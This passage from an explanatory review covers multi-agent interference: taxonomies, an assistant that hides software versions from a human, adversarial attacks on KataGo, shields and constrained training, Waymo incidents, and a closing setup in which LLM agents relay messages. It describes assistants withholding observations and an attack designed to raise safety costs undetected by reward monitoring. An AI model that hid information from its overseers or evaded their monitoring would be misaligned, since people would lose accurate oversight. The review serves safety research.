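The distinction between specification and performance is less clear for a learned policy. If an agent doesn't observe its neighbour because its sensor can't reach far enough, that is a performance insufficiency. If the designer left the neighbour out of the input, it is a specification insufficiency. Altmann and colleagues chose the four numbers their agents observe, so both of their cases are specification problems in this sense. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could also be interpreted as a kind of systematic fault, and Altmann and colleagues do roughly this when they call insufficient specification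 the fault.

### Whether an action removed information

The fourth approach concerns changes to a human's observations. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI assistant that shares a human's goals would ever have a reason to make the human's observations worse. The human and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, and each observes only part of the world.

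The definition needs a precise sense of "worse". One observation is at most as informative as another if someone could produce the first from the second without knowing the true state, for instance by deleting a line or adding noise. Let O(o | s, a) be the probability that the human observes o when the assistant takes action a and the state is s. An action â is observation-interfering if the assistant has another action a with the same effect on the next state and the immediate reward, and there is a random procedure F such that

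$$O(\hat o \mid s, \hat a) = \sum_{o} F(\hat o \mid o)\; O(o \mid s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

while no procedure works in the opposite direction. This must hold whatever the human does at that moment.

In a simple case, the assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment yields −0.5 points on average, so the human should do nothing and get 0. If the assistant turns on logging first, the human can run the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, which raises the average to 0.5. Leaving logging off is observation-interfering, and the optimal assistant turns it on.

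The optimal choice is different when the assistant knows something it can't tell the human. In the paper's main example, the human asks for a list of the ten CUDA versions and sees which are available. Only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. It can hide any combination of versions, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions. All of these are observation-interfering except hiding nothing. The human gets 1 point for installing a version that is available and compatible. Suppose six versions are available and two of those are compatible. With the full list, the human has a one in three chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant hides the incompatible versions, any available version the human sees will work. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant hides versions.

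This seems to conflict with the standard result in decision theory that extra information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict with a second definition, which compares whole policies and assumes the human knows the rule by which the assistant chooses its actions. If the rule is to hide exactly the incompatible versions, the human can tell from the shortened list which available versions are compatible, which the full list could not show. The assistant interferes at the policy level only if it could have followed another rule that had the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gave the human strictly more information.

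They then prove that every game of this kind has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level. If an optimal assistant withholds information, they replace its policy with the more informative one. The human can then use F to scramble the better observation into the poorer one and act exactly as before, so the pair loses nothing. Since each replacement might allow another, they choose the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state.

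The theorem guarantees only that such a pair exists, and the human may have to behave strangely for it to work. In another example, an assistant needs to learn whether a user prefers machines with strong graphics chips, but only two ordinary machines are available. If the user picks the one they like better, the assistant's best response is to disguise one machine as a graphics machine and observe the user's choice, which is interference at both levels. The user and assistant could do equally well without the disguise, but only if the user chose between the ordinary machines in a way that signaled their preference about graphics chips.

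Human error can also make interference worthwhile. Suppose the better of two commands is worth 7 or 1, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A common model of imperfect choice has the human pick the better command with probability eᵘ/(eᵘ + 1), where u is that command's expected value. With a full manual, the human knows the exact value and earns 3.86 on average. With a short summary that says only which command is better, the human always expects that command to be worth 4 and earns 3.93 on average, slightly more despite having less information.

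Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though with more uncertainty. They also point out defects in their definition, such as that hiding a fact the human already knows can count as interference.

Interference in this sense means removing information from an observation, whereas interference between learned policies requires a harmful or wasteful action. An assistant that hides incompatible software interferes with the human's observation but helps the human. The rover whose flashlight misleads another rover may reveal more of the ground than darkness would, so it removes no information, but the second rover may still respond badly to what it sees.

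### The same four cases under each scheme

Altmann and colleagues themselves applied the safety terms to chasing and blocking. The other entries in this table come from applying each scheme's definitions to the cases.

| Case | Manheim | Hammond and colleagues | Fault, error and failure | ISO 21448 | Emmons and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chasing:** one agent trails another and collects no coins | Coordination failure or accidental steering | Miscoordination by the designer's goal; no failure by the agents' own rewards | Fault in the agents' rewards and observations; the failure is wasted steps | Insufficient specification, but no hazard | Not interference |
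| **Blocking:** two agents get stuck at a door | Coordination failure | Miscoordination or conflict | The same fault; the failure is that neither arrives | Insufficient specification | Not interference |
| **Fallen adversary:** a runner falls at the sight of a blocker on the ground | Adversarial optimisation | None of the three failure modes; security and distribution shift as risk factors | Fault in the runner's policy; the failure is its fall | Performance insufficiency, unless it counts as an attack | Not interference |
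| **Spreading fault:** one agent's bad actions destabilise its teammates | Goal co-option for the source; accidental steering for the others | Miscoordination, with network effects as a risk factor | Each agent's failure is a fault for the next | Malfunction of the source (ISO 26262); performance insufficiency in the others | Not interference |

The chase is the clearest case of disagreement because its classification depends on whose goal counts. The designer wants all the coins collected quickly, and by that standard the two agents miscoordinate. But each agent earns points only for its own coins. Agent 2 finishes with 5 × 50 − 20 = 230 points, ignoring discounting. If Agent 1 took even one coin, Agent 2 would lose 50 points and save fewer than 20 steps. So if Agent 2 is already taking its shortest route, no other outcome helps Agent 1 without hurting Agent 2, and by the agents' own rewards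 the chase is neither miscoordination nor conflict. This supports Altmann and colleagues' view that the designer translated the goal badly.

At the door, both agents end with −30 points even though both could have reached their targets, so the outcome meets the definition of conflict. Miscoordination is still the more natural label. Hammond and colleagues use it for two cars on the same road. The cars have slightly different goals, but a collision would hurt both far more than getting ahead would help either.

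The fallen adversary doesn't fit any of Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes because the runner and the blocker want opposite things and nobody expects them to cooperate. Their scheme instead treats failures that come from an agent's incompetence or vulnerability under its risk factors. ISO 21448 has a more awkward gap. It covers the effects of other road users but excludes cybersecurity threats, and a separate standard covers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. Someone who lies down in the road because they know it makes a particular car swerve hasn't broken into any system, but isn't an ordinary road user either. A person lying in the road could therefore fall under either standard, or possibly neither, depending on why they are there.

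Manheim's label for the source of the spreading fault depends on how the fault arose. Shefin and colleagues replaced an agent's actions with bad ones in their experiments, which matches a form of goal co-option that Manheim calls output interception. A broken motor could produce the same movements without any opponent, and then no class would fit the source. The repeating chain of fault, error and failure covers both cases, because the reason for one agent's failure doesn't change its effect on the next agent. But the chain can describe almost any sequence of events, so it rules out very little.

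Classifications of failures in language-model teams also depend on the systems their authors examined. The best known is MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* summarises it as 14 failure modes in three groups: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. A language model can assign these labels to written logs, and its labels agree closely with those of human experts. But *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compared MAST with failures among agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Several MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history or repeating a step, depend on a shared process and don't arise there. Other failures, such as a capability that no other agent discovers, are missing from MAST. Robots that exchange no messages differ even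 more from the systems whose logs MAST describes.

### Changed observation or physical obstruction?

Neither Hammond and colleagues' failure modes nor the chain of fault, error and failure distinguishes a robot that misreads its neighbour from one that can't get past it.

Two of the schemes make a related distinction, between avoidable and unavoidable failures. Manheim's definition requires the agent's own behaviour to harm its outcome, and ISO 21448 requires an insufficiency in the vehicle. A robot that is boxed in with no better move available arguably meets neither condition. But an avoidable failure can still be physical, as when a robot sees an obstacle clearly and steers into it. Manheim's line between real changes and false evidence doesn't separate physical failures from those caused by what the agent observes either. The fallen blocker is really on the ground, so its behaviour counts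 as a real change, even though the masking experiment showed that it harmed the runner through what the runner observed.

Only Emmons and colleagues' definition excludes physical effects by construction, because it compares actions that have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward. It therefore excludes all four cases, since taking a coin, standing in a doorway, lying on the ground and making a wrong move all change the state.

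Even a version of the definition without that restriction would miss the fallen adversary, because a definition based on lost information can't identify agents that receive everything and respond badly to it. The runner still receives the positions of the blocker's joints. Masking those positions removes information, yet it helped the runner. This doesn't contradict the theorem about optimal policies, because the runner's policy is far from optimal.

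It is also unclear how a fault spreads from one agent to another. Shefin and colleagues note that agents indirectly observe each other through the environment, but their contagion graph doesn't show whether a particular influence travelled that way. An experimenter could check by replaying the episode and showing agent 1 a recording of agent 3 behaving normally while the real agent 3 misbehaves. If agent 1 then acts as it did before the fault, the fault reached it through its observations. If agent 1 still fails, either agent 3 affected it in some other way or the recording gave it the wrong position for agent 3.

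## What reduces interference, and what does each remedy cost?

A remedy can act on the policy that reacts badly, on the agent that provokes the reaction, or on the action itself just before a robot carries it out. A fourth approach changes the training objective so that safety counts separately from reward. (The hand-made rewards and observations that got agents past each other in the coin and two-room tasks only help with failures that someone already understands.)

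### Practising against attacks

The obvious way to fix a misled policy is to train it against the agent that misled it. Retraining the runner against the fallen blocker protected it from that blocker but not from the next one. Go seems like a better setting for this approach because an opponent can influence KataGo only through legal moves, and the ring attack is simple enough that people can teach novices to defend against it.

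*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, examines three defences. The first was KataGo's own extra practice on ring positions, which had grown to a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, then a new adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The third was the transformer program.

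All three defended programs did well against the original adversary, which won only 2.5% of its games even against the transformer. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against frozen copies of these programs. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to train its victim.

| Defence | Victim's search per move (visits) | New adversary's wins | Adversary's computation |
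|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The adversary in the first row gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, without using a ring. The rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from taking a stone back, which saves a group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively dead. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and a newer ring attack to the training. The May 2024 version still lost to a different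 ring attack.

After nine rounds of training, KataGo could escape the attack by searching longer. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the defended program got worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from when both used equal search. Total training computation rose from 21,681 to 28,296 days on one graphics processor, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

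The transformer result is weaker evidence that attacks need little computation. Its adversary used more than four times as much computation as the transformer. The transformer had trained only briefly and needed 32,768 visits to play at the level of top humans.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that the average probability of a successful ring attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, that figure covers only the existing ring adversary. The pure transformer also looked safe against that adversary, but proved vulnerable when a new one was trained against it.

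KataGo seems to learn each kind of ring separately. The new rings differ mainly in size and in the small group of enemy stones inside them, and a human hardly notices the difference. An amateur can nearly always defend by capturing the inner group first.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a whole population of policies might discover such attacks automatically. A test in the fighting game Street Fighter gives this idea limited support. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that policies from two such methods, PSRO and league training, were mostly harder for a trained opponent to exploit than a policy from single-player training. People could still beat them fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and timing low kicks.

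The theory behind some defences does not apply when there are more than two parties. Peng and colleagues point out that PATROL, which looks for the best balance between resisting attacks and doing the task, assumes one victim and one adversary with opposite interests. The neutral bystanders in their setting violate both assumptions.

### Adversaries that still want to cooperate

In cooperative games, training against an adversary tends to fail because the adversary doesn't do its part, so the victim learns nothing.

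Lauffer, Shah and colleagues found a way round this. In Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, the adversary may choose only policies that would be a best response to some possible partner:

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \ \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}$$

Here O_i is the adversary's objective, such as a low reward for the victim, and BR is the set of best responses. A cook that walks anticlockwise round the kitchen is a best response because it works well with another cook that does the same, while a cook that stands in front of the plates all day is not a best response to any partner.

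The adversary trains only to earn reward when playing with a second policy, the manipulator. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that the adversary, by adapting to it, becomes a bad partner for the victim. The manipulator must therefore calculate how its behaviour will change the adversary's next learning steps, which takes a lot of computation.

An adversary of this kind revealed that an Overcooked agent trained by self-play relied on both cooks moving clockwise. The agent scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 when paired with the adversary, which moved anticlockwise.

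Lauffer and colleagues also trained policies to withstand such partners, in a game where two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour. A self-play agent earned 0.98 with its training partner but only 0.16 against the more damaging of two attacks. An agent trained against rational adversaries earned 0.93 in training and 0.84 under the same attack. Agents given ordinary adversarial training earned nothing. The agents couldn't observe each other's positions, so the test mostly measures how well they cope with a partner that prefers another colour. It doesn't show that they would react better to misleading observations.

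### Rewarding an agent for the options it leaves others

One can also train the agent that causes the trouble. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to its reward for what other agents will still be able to do once it has finished:

$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

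The agent's ordinary reward is r₁, and a terminal state ends its task. V(s′) is the return another agent can expect if the first agent leaves the world in s′. Because the designer may not know who comes next or what they want, the formula averages over several possible functions V, weighted by their probabilities P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent values its own reward and everyone else's, respectively.

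The designer can penalise harm without rewarding help by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then gets no extra reward for leaving others better off than they were at the start.

In one gridworld, two agents visit a factory in turn to make a box, and there is only one key. With α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make anything. With a small positive α₂, the first agent returns the key on its way out and loses little or no reward by doing so. With a large α₂, it also carries materials to the factory for the second agent. The first agent loses more reward by doing this than the second gains, so their average reward falls.

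A second version of the formula replaces the sum with the probability that the next agent will be able to start its task. In another gridworld, five agents may need a key to a mail room, but each can enter only some of the rooms where the first agent could leave it. Two of the five can reach the nearest place, four can reach a second, and all five can reach a distant one. The first agent loses 1 point for each step it takes. At α₂ = 1, making the key available to four agents instead of two adds only 0.4 points, so the first agent leaves it at the nearest place. At α₂ = 5, the same improvement adds 2 points, and the agent walks to the second place. At α₂ = 25, it goes to the distant one.

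How well the formula penalises interference depends on what V measures. If V measures the best the other agent could possibly do, the formula would hardly penalise a blocker for lying on the ground, because a competent runner would run past. The runner's fall affects V only if V describes what the runner's actual policy will do. The designer therefore needs to know the other agent's weaknesses as well as its goals.

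Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use a shared kitchen to show how a wrong guess about another agent can cause harm. An agent that assumed the next cook had the same abilities as itself cleaned up after using peanuts but didn't disinfect, so a cook with an allergy couldn't use the kitchen. They also warn that an agent may delay finishing its task to avoid the penalty.

The formula doesn't help two robots that meet at a door, because it applies only when the other agents act after the first has finished. It also depends on the goodwill of whoever trains the first agent, since a negative α₂ rewards that agent for harming the others.

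### Replacing an action before it does damage

A shield monitors the actions a policy chooses and replaces any that would break a safety rule before they reach the environment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shielding from one learning agent to several.

The central shield receives the actions of all the agents at once. Suppose a blue robot stays where it is and an orange robot to its right tries to move left into the blue robot's cell. The shield changes the joint action from "stay, left" to "stay, stay" and penalizes the orange robot so that it learns not to try again. If several changes would make the joint action safe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible.

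To build a shield, someone must first supply a safety rule in a formal language, such as "two robots are never in the same cell", and a rough model of the environment. The model needs only enough detail to predict violations, which in this example means the distance between the robots and how each pair of moves changes it. A program then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds all the states from which the shield can enforce the rule forever. The shield allows only actions that lead to these states, so it also blocks moves that are harmless now but would make a later collision unavoidable.

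The researchers tested this with CQ-learning agents on four small maps, two agents at a time.

| Map | No shield: collisions | No shield: reward | Central shield: reward | Several small shields: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Both kinds of shield reduced collisions to zero on every map, probably counted over all ten test episodes. The central shield also raised the reward on three maps. Larger penalties for collisions were a poor substitute, because independent learners still collided on some maps, and on two of them they learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on their targets.

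The computation needed to build the central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't build one for more than two agents on these maps. They therefore divided each map into blocks of 3 × 3 cells, each with its own small shield, and an agent must request permission before it crosses into the next block. Waiting for permission may explain the lower rewards in the last column. In two open-space tasks with four agents, similar small shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes, compared with about 207 collisions without shields in the first task and about 14,419 in the second. In the second task, the agents without a shield earned higher rewards.

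A central shield would protect robot A from the new robot B even though B's behavior has changed, because it checks what both robots are about to do. But the policy still makes the same bad choice, and the shield only stops the resulting hazard. A shield that only forbids collisions won't stop the two robots from waiting at a door forever. The shield also has to control B, which may belong to somebody else.

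### Shields that work separately

If each robot has its own shield and can't find out what the other will do, the team gives up reward to stay safe. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example much like the door. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. Because each shield must guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, both must forbid 1. The team can then only play (0, 0), even if (1, 0) is safe and would earn more reward. In the door example, shields like these would keep both robots from ever entering.

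One remedy is a contract between agents. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1's shield can allow 1 again. A program checks all the promises together before any agent relies on them, and a learning algorithm picks the set of promises with the highest team reward. The robots at the door would then have an agreement about who waits, which they lacked before. The guarantee covers only agents that carry the matching shields, so a new robot without one could still drive into a robot that relies on the contract.

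Local shields can also be used when agents see only part of their environment. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that they made such agents safer while preserving or improving their performance.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for a model and a written rule. The agents learn what is unsafe from the violations they commit. Each agent i has a network that gives a score F_i between 0 and 1 to each of its own actions, and it may use any action that scores above 0.5. A joint score combines them:

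$$F(s,a) = \max\big(D(s,a),\; \min_i F_i(s,a_i)\big)$$

Training pushes F towards 0 for joint actions that caused a violation and towards 1 for the others. F can be low only if the smallest F_i is also low, so at least one agent's shield must forbid its part of the dangerous combination. If two robots collide in a doorway, for example, at least one of them will no longer be allowed to enter in that situation. The extra term D lets the networks represent a combination as safe even when an individual shield forbids it. The design also guarantees that every agent always has at least one permitted action.

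Melcer and colleagues' shield reduced unsafe actions to about zero in a navigation task and two Overcooked kitchens. In the kitchens, shielded agents earned nearly as much reward as unshielded ones. In the navigation task they earned more, because unshielded agents first learned to crash on purpose, which ended the episode and avoided the penalty for further steps. The shield requires full observability and at least one safe action in every state, which a vehicle moving too fast to stop does not have. The agents also have to collide many times before the shield can prevent collisions, which is acceptable in simulation but not with real robots.

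### Taking the filter away

For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a filter that finds the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Let h be the gap between two robots minus a safety margin. The filter requires

$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where ḣ is the rate at which the gap changes. With α = 2, two robots whose gap exceeds the margin by half a metre may approach each other at up to 1 metre per second, but only at 0.2 metres per second once the excess is down to 10 centimetres.

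Each pair of robots adds one such condition, so 20 robots have 190. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that one joint calculation for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between control commands. A policy on its own takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. The joint calculation also requires every robot's position and intended action.

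Switching the filter off after training is a bad idea. A policy trained with the filter, using a standard algorithm, collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The filter had corrected every dangerous action the policy proposed during training, so proposing dangerous actions appeared to work.

Gadipudi and colleagues trained the policy only on the actions the robots carried out after the filter corrected them. They also trained it to imitate the filter in artificial situations just short of a collision, which filtered training almost never produces. Policies that used only local observations then had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. In the most crowded scenes, about 5% to 7% of robots didn't reach their goals. A policy trained with three robots had no collisions when tested with up to eight.

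The paper also proves an upper limit on the risk of collision, but the proof assumes that training covered the states the robots encounter in use. The condition for each pair of robots depends on what both do, and all the robots in these tests ran the same policy. The method does not protect a robot from another robot that runs a different policy and approaches too fast.

### A limit on expected harm

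Constrained training puts safety into the objective. Each agent i has a safety cost Cⁱ, for example 1 for each collision, and a limit cⁱ. The agents maximise reward subject to these limits:

$$\max_{\pi} \; E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C^i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le c^i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Many algorithms enforce the constraint with a penalty whose weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Unlike a shield, the constraint applies to the average cost, so it allows some violations. That average also depends on the other agents' behavior.

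In the door example, suppose A may have at most 0.05 collisions per meeting. The old B enters with probability 0.1, so A can enter in half of all meetings. The constraint lowers A's expected reward from 17 to 11. With the new B, the same policy collides in 40% of meetings, eight times the limit, because training enforced the constraint only with the partners A met there.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested such policies with an attack that slightly alters the observations of a few agents, using full knowledge of the policies and critics. The attack first computes which actions by those agents would do the most harm, assuming the other agents respond as well as they can. It then searches for small changes to the observations that make the policies choose those actions.

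The table shows results for three of six agents in a simulated task where robot hands turn an object. The noise changed the observations at random within the same limits as the attack.

| Training algorithm | Normal: reward | Normal: cost | Random noise: reward | Random noise: cost | Attack: reward | Attack: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 66.1 | 497.4 | 128.8 | 537.6 | 129.8 |
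| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 0.0 | 597.4 | 0.0 | 626.6 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 7.2 | 609.7 | 8.1 | 634.9 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 26.9 | 501.9 | 46.9 | 552.4 | 46.8 |

The attack raised the safety cost for all four algorithms but left the reward about the same, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have missed it. Random noise raised the safety cost just as much for MACPO and HASAC-Lag, although Zhu and colleagues emphasise how much better their attack is than simpler ones. In those two cases, the noise also lowered the reward by 5% to 8%, so the attack's advantage was that it was harder to detect.

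It is unclear how far this carries over to agents that merely behave differently. An ordinary robot can change only the parts of another robot's observation that describe itself and the things it touches, and it doesn't know the other robot's network. But the attack had to keep its changes small, while a robot that lies down or drives the wrong way changes an observation a great deal.

The results don't answer this question because they report the cost only for the whole team. The agents with correct observations were in the relevant situation, since three teammates had started to act strangely, but nobody recorded whether these agents made harmful choices themselves or only suffered from their teammates' choices. A direct test would leave all observations intact, replace one agent with an adversary, and measure the safety costs of the other agents.

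Operators have to monitor both reward and safety cost whether or not that test is done, because either can change without the other. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the cost that the critic predicts with the cost that occurs. In the door example, this comparison would reveal the problem quickly, since A's critic predicts a collision in one attempt out of ten and collisions would occur in four out of five.

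### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it reduced in tests | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions | Someone has already found the attack | The original Go adversary's wins, to zero | Constant updating, since new adversaries won most games |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | The search finds the attacks that matter | Wins by earlier adversaries, to a few percent | 31% more computation and weaker ordinary play |
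| Training against rational adversaries | Partners follow some sensible plan | Losses with an incompatible partner (0.84 instead of 0.16) | Expensive training and slightly less reward with familiar partners |
| Considerate rewards | The designer knows what later agents want and can do | Tasks that the first agent made impossible for the next | Extra work for the first agent |
| Central or block-by-block shield | A safety rule, a rough model and control of every agent | Collisions, to zero | Poor scaling, delays and sometimes less reward |
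| Contracts between separate shields | Every agent keeps its promise | In the two-agent example, the loss of safe joint actions | A model, and a search for promises that fit together |
| Learned shields | Full observability and a safe action in every state | Unsafe actions, to about zero by the end of training | Violations during learning |
| Imitating a filter | All robots run the same policy, in states that training covered | Collisions, to zero in 1,800 episodes | A central filter during training, and some missed goals |
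| Constrained training | Partners and inputs stay as they were in training | Not measured against unconstrained training in the 2026 study | Reward given up to stay within the limit |

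## Does this happen outside small simulations?

This happens in Go. KataGo faces the same board and rules in public matches as in the laboratory, and the ring attack works in both. It is less clear whether it happens with cars and robots, because a simulated street leaves out most of what is on a real one, and outsiders can't rerun a real incident with one vehicle removed. Experiments with language-model agents use real models but invented tasks.

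### Four cars at a simulated intersection

Samak and Samak (2021), in *AutoDRIVE*, trained simulated model cars to cross a four-way intersection without colliding or driving over a lane marking. In one version, a single car learned while a simple program drove the other three at different speeds. In the other, all four cars learned at once. After training, the single learner crossed safely "almost every time", but the four learners had a "significantly low chance of success". The work is a student project and gives no exact success rates.

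Each car received 14 numbers. Two gave the position of its goal relative to the car, and the other 12 gave the relative position, relative heading and speed of the three other cars. So the cars had full information about each other's current movements, but not about each other's goals.

Samak and Samak trained a separate policy for each version and tested it only there, so their results do not show that a policy that worked among programmed cars failed among learning ones. The versions also differed in how the cars restarted. In the first, all the cars restarted together, so the lone learner met much the same traffic every time. In the second, each car restarted on its own, so one could vanish from the road and reappear at its starting point while the others were still crossing. Samak and Samak attribute the low success to this randomness.

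Success was also harder with four learners, at least when it meant that all of them crossed safely at once. If each car independently succeeded 80% of the time, all four would succeed together only 41% of the time.

Some of the failures were probably unavoidable. The throttle was fixed at 80% of its maximum and the policy could only steer left, steer right or go straight, so a car could not brake to let another go first. Samak and Samak report moments in training when a car could not have avoided a collision or a lane marking.

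The learning curves fit the earlier account of non-stationarity. The lone learner's reward rose and settled within a million steps. Training with four learners was unstable, even though it ran for up to 2.5 million steps, and the cars sometimes switched rapidly between steering commands. Constant reactions to each other's swerves would explain this behavior, but so would too little training.

Samak and Samak observed that four learners did worse than one. It is an inference that the other cars' behaviour led any particular car into a bad choice. A direct test would put the lone learner's frozen policy among three cars from the four-learner version. Peng and colleagues' bystander cars are better evidence that traffic can make a trained driver fail, but the researchers had trained those cars to cause failures.

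### Driverless cars on real streets

In one well-documented case, on 6 December 2025, two robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, touched while turning round on a dead-end street in San Francisco. A third was coming downhill and couldn't get past. Waymo called the collision "minor contact at low speed", according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The company also said that the cars were empty and that it was looking into the matter.

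ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the third car "appeared to have stopped when it sensed them". This account is based on a bystander's video, not the car's own records. It also describes a case of blocking, since a careful human driver would have stopped there too.

If there was interference, it happened a little earlier, while the first two cars were turning. Each was near another car making an unusual manoeuvre in a narrow space, and at least one of them made a move that ended in contact. That car may have wrongly predicted what the other would do, misjudged the gap, or had no safe move left. The collision and the obstruction are established, but Waymo's published statement doesn't give a cause, so the mechanism remains uncertain.

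KTVU also reports that on the following Tuesday, one Waymo had trouble entering a garage in the South of Market district, and several of the company's cars stopped traffic in both directions. One car's problem spread to others, but the cars behind it may have had nowhere else to go.

A much larger breakdown two weeks later is weak evidence of interference, because the cars had a common problem, a power outage. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Many of the cars would presumably have stalled even with no other driverless car nearby. Some may have stopped only because another car was stuck in front of them,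 but the total doesn't count these cars separately.

Bloomberg's article on the same outage, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), reports that the company says it has programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. A car will also occasionally "request a confirmation check" before it proceeds. The cars' behavior does not come from multi-agent reinforcement learning alone, so failure rates from the simulations don't carry over to them.

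The cars could still block each other. Altmann and colleagues' planning agents had no training, and they blocked each other at the door. A rule such as the four-way stop can prevent that kind of deadlock by settling who goes first, as long as the cars agree on who arrived first. It doesn't help when two cars are turning round on a dead-end street.

Encounters between driverless cars should become more common as fleets grow, because doubling the number of cars in a district roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the service spreads to 15 US cities and beyond.

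Software updates could cause another problem. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, told KTVU that Waymo's engineers can fix a fault and immediately update the whole fleet. All the Waymos around another company's car might then start to behave differently on the same day, which would put that car in the position of robot A at the door when someone replaced its partner. This follows from how the updates work, but none of these reports describes a case of it.

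### Robots that share a floor

There is little evidence from physical robots. Samak and Samak ran a learned policy on a physical model car, but that policy had learned to steer by imitating a human driver, and the car drove alone. They ran the intersection policies only in simulation.

In the clearest case with physical robots, a wheeled robot left its group to join an adversary, but Li and colleagues had trained that adversary to cause such failures. Nakao and colleagues' method worked on real robots, but we can't tell from that how often robots accidentally get stuck without it.

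### When one agent writes what another reads

A language-model agent observes text, including its instructions, the results of any tools it uses and, in a team, messages from other agents. A warehouse robot can change what its neighbour's camera shows only by moving or altering something in view, but an agent that sends messages can also report things that aren't there, and the receiver may have no other source of information.

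In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a task in which this was the case. Two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator picks four cells and sends them, with their true values, to the first drone, the relay. The relay passes the list on to the second drone, the receiver, which can't see the map. The receiver chooses a cell, then the relay chooses from the remaining three. Both have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

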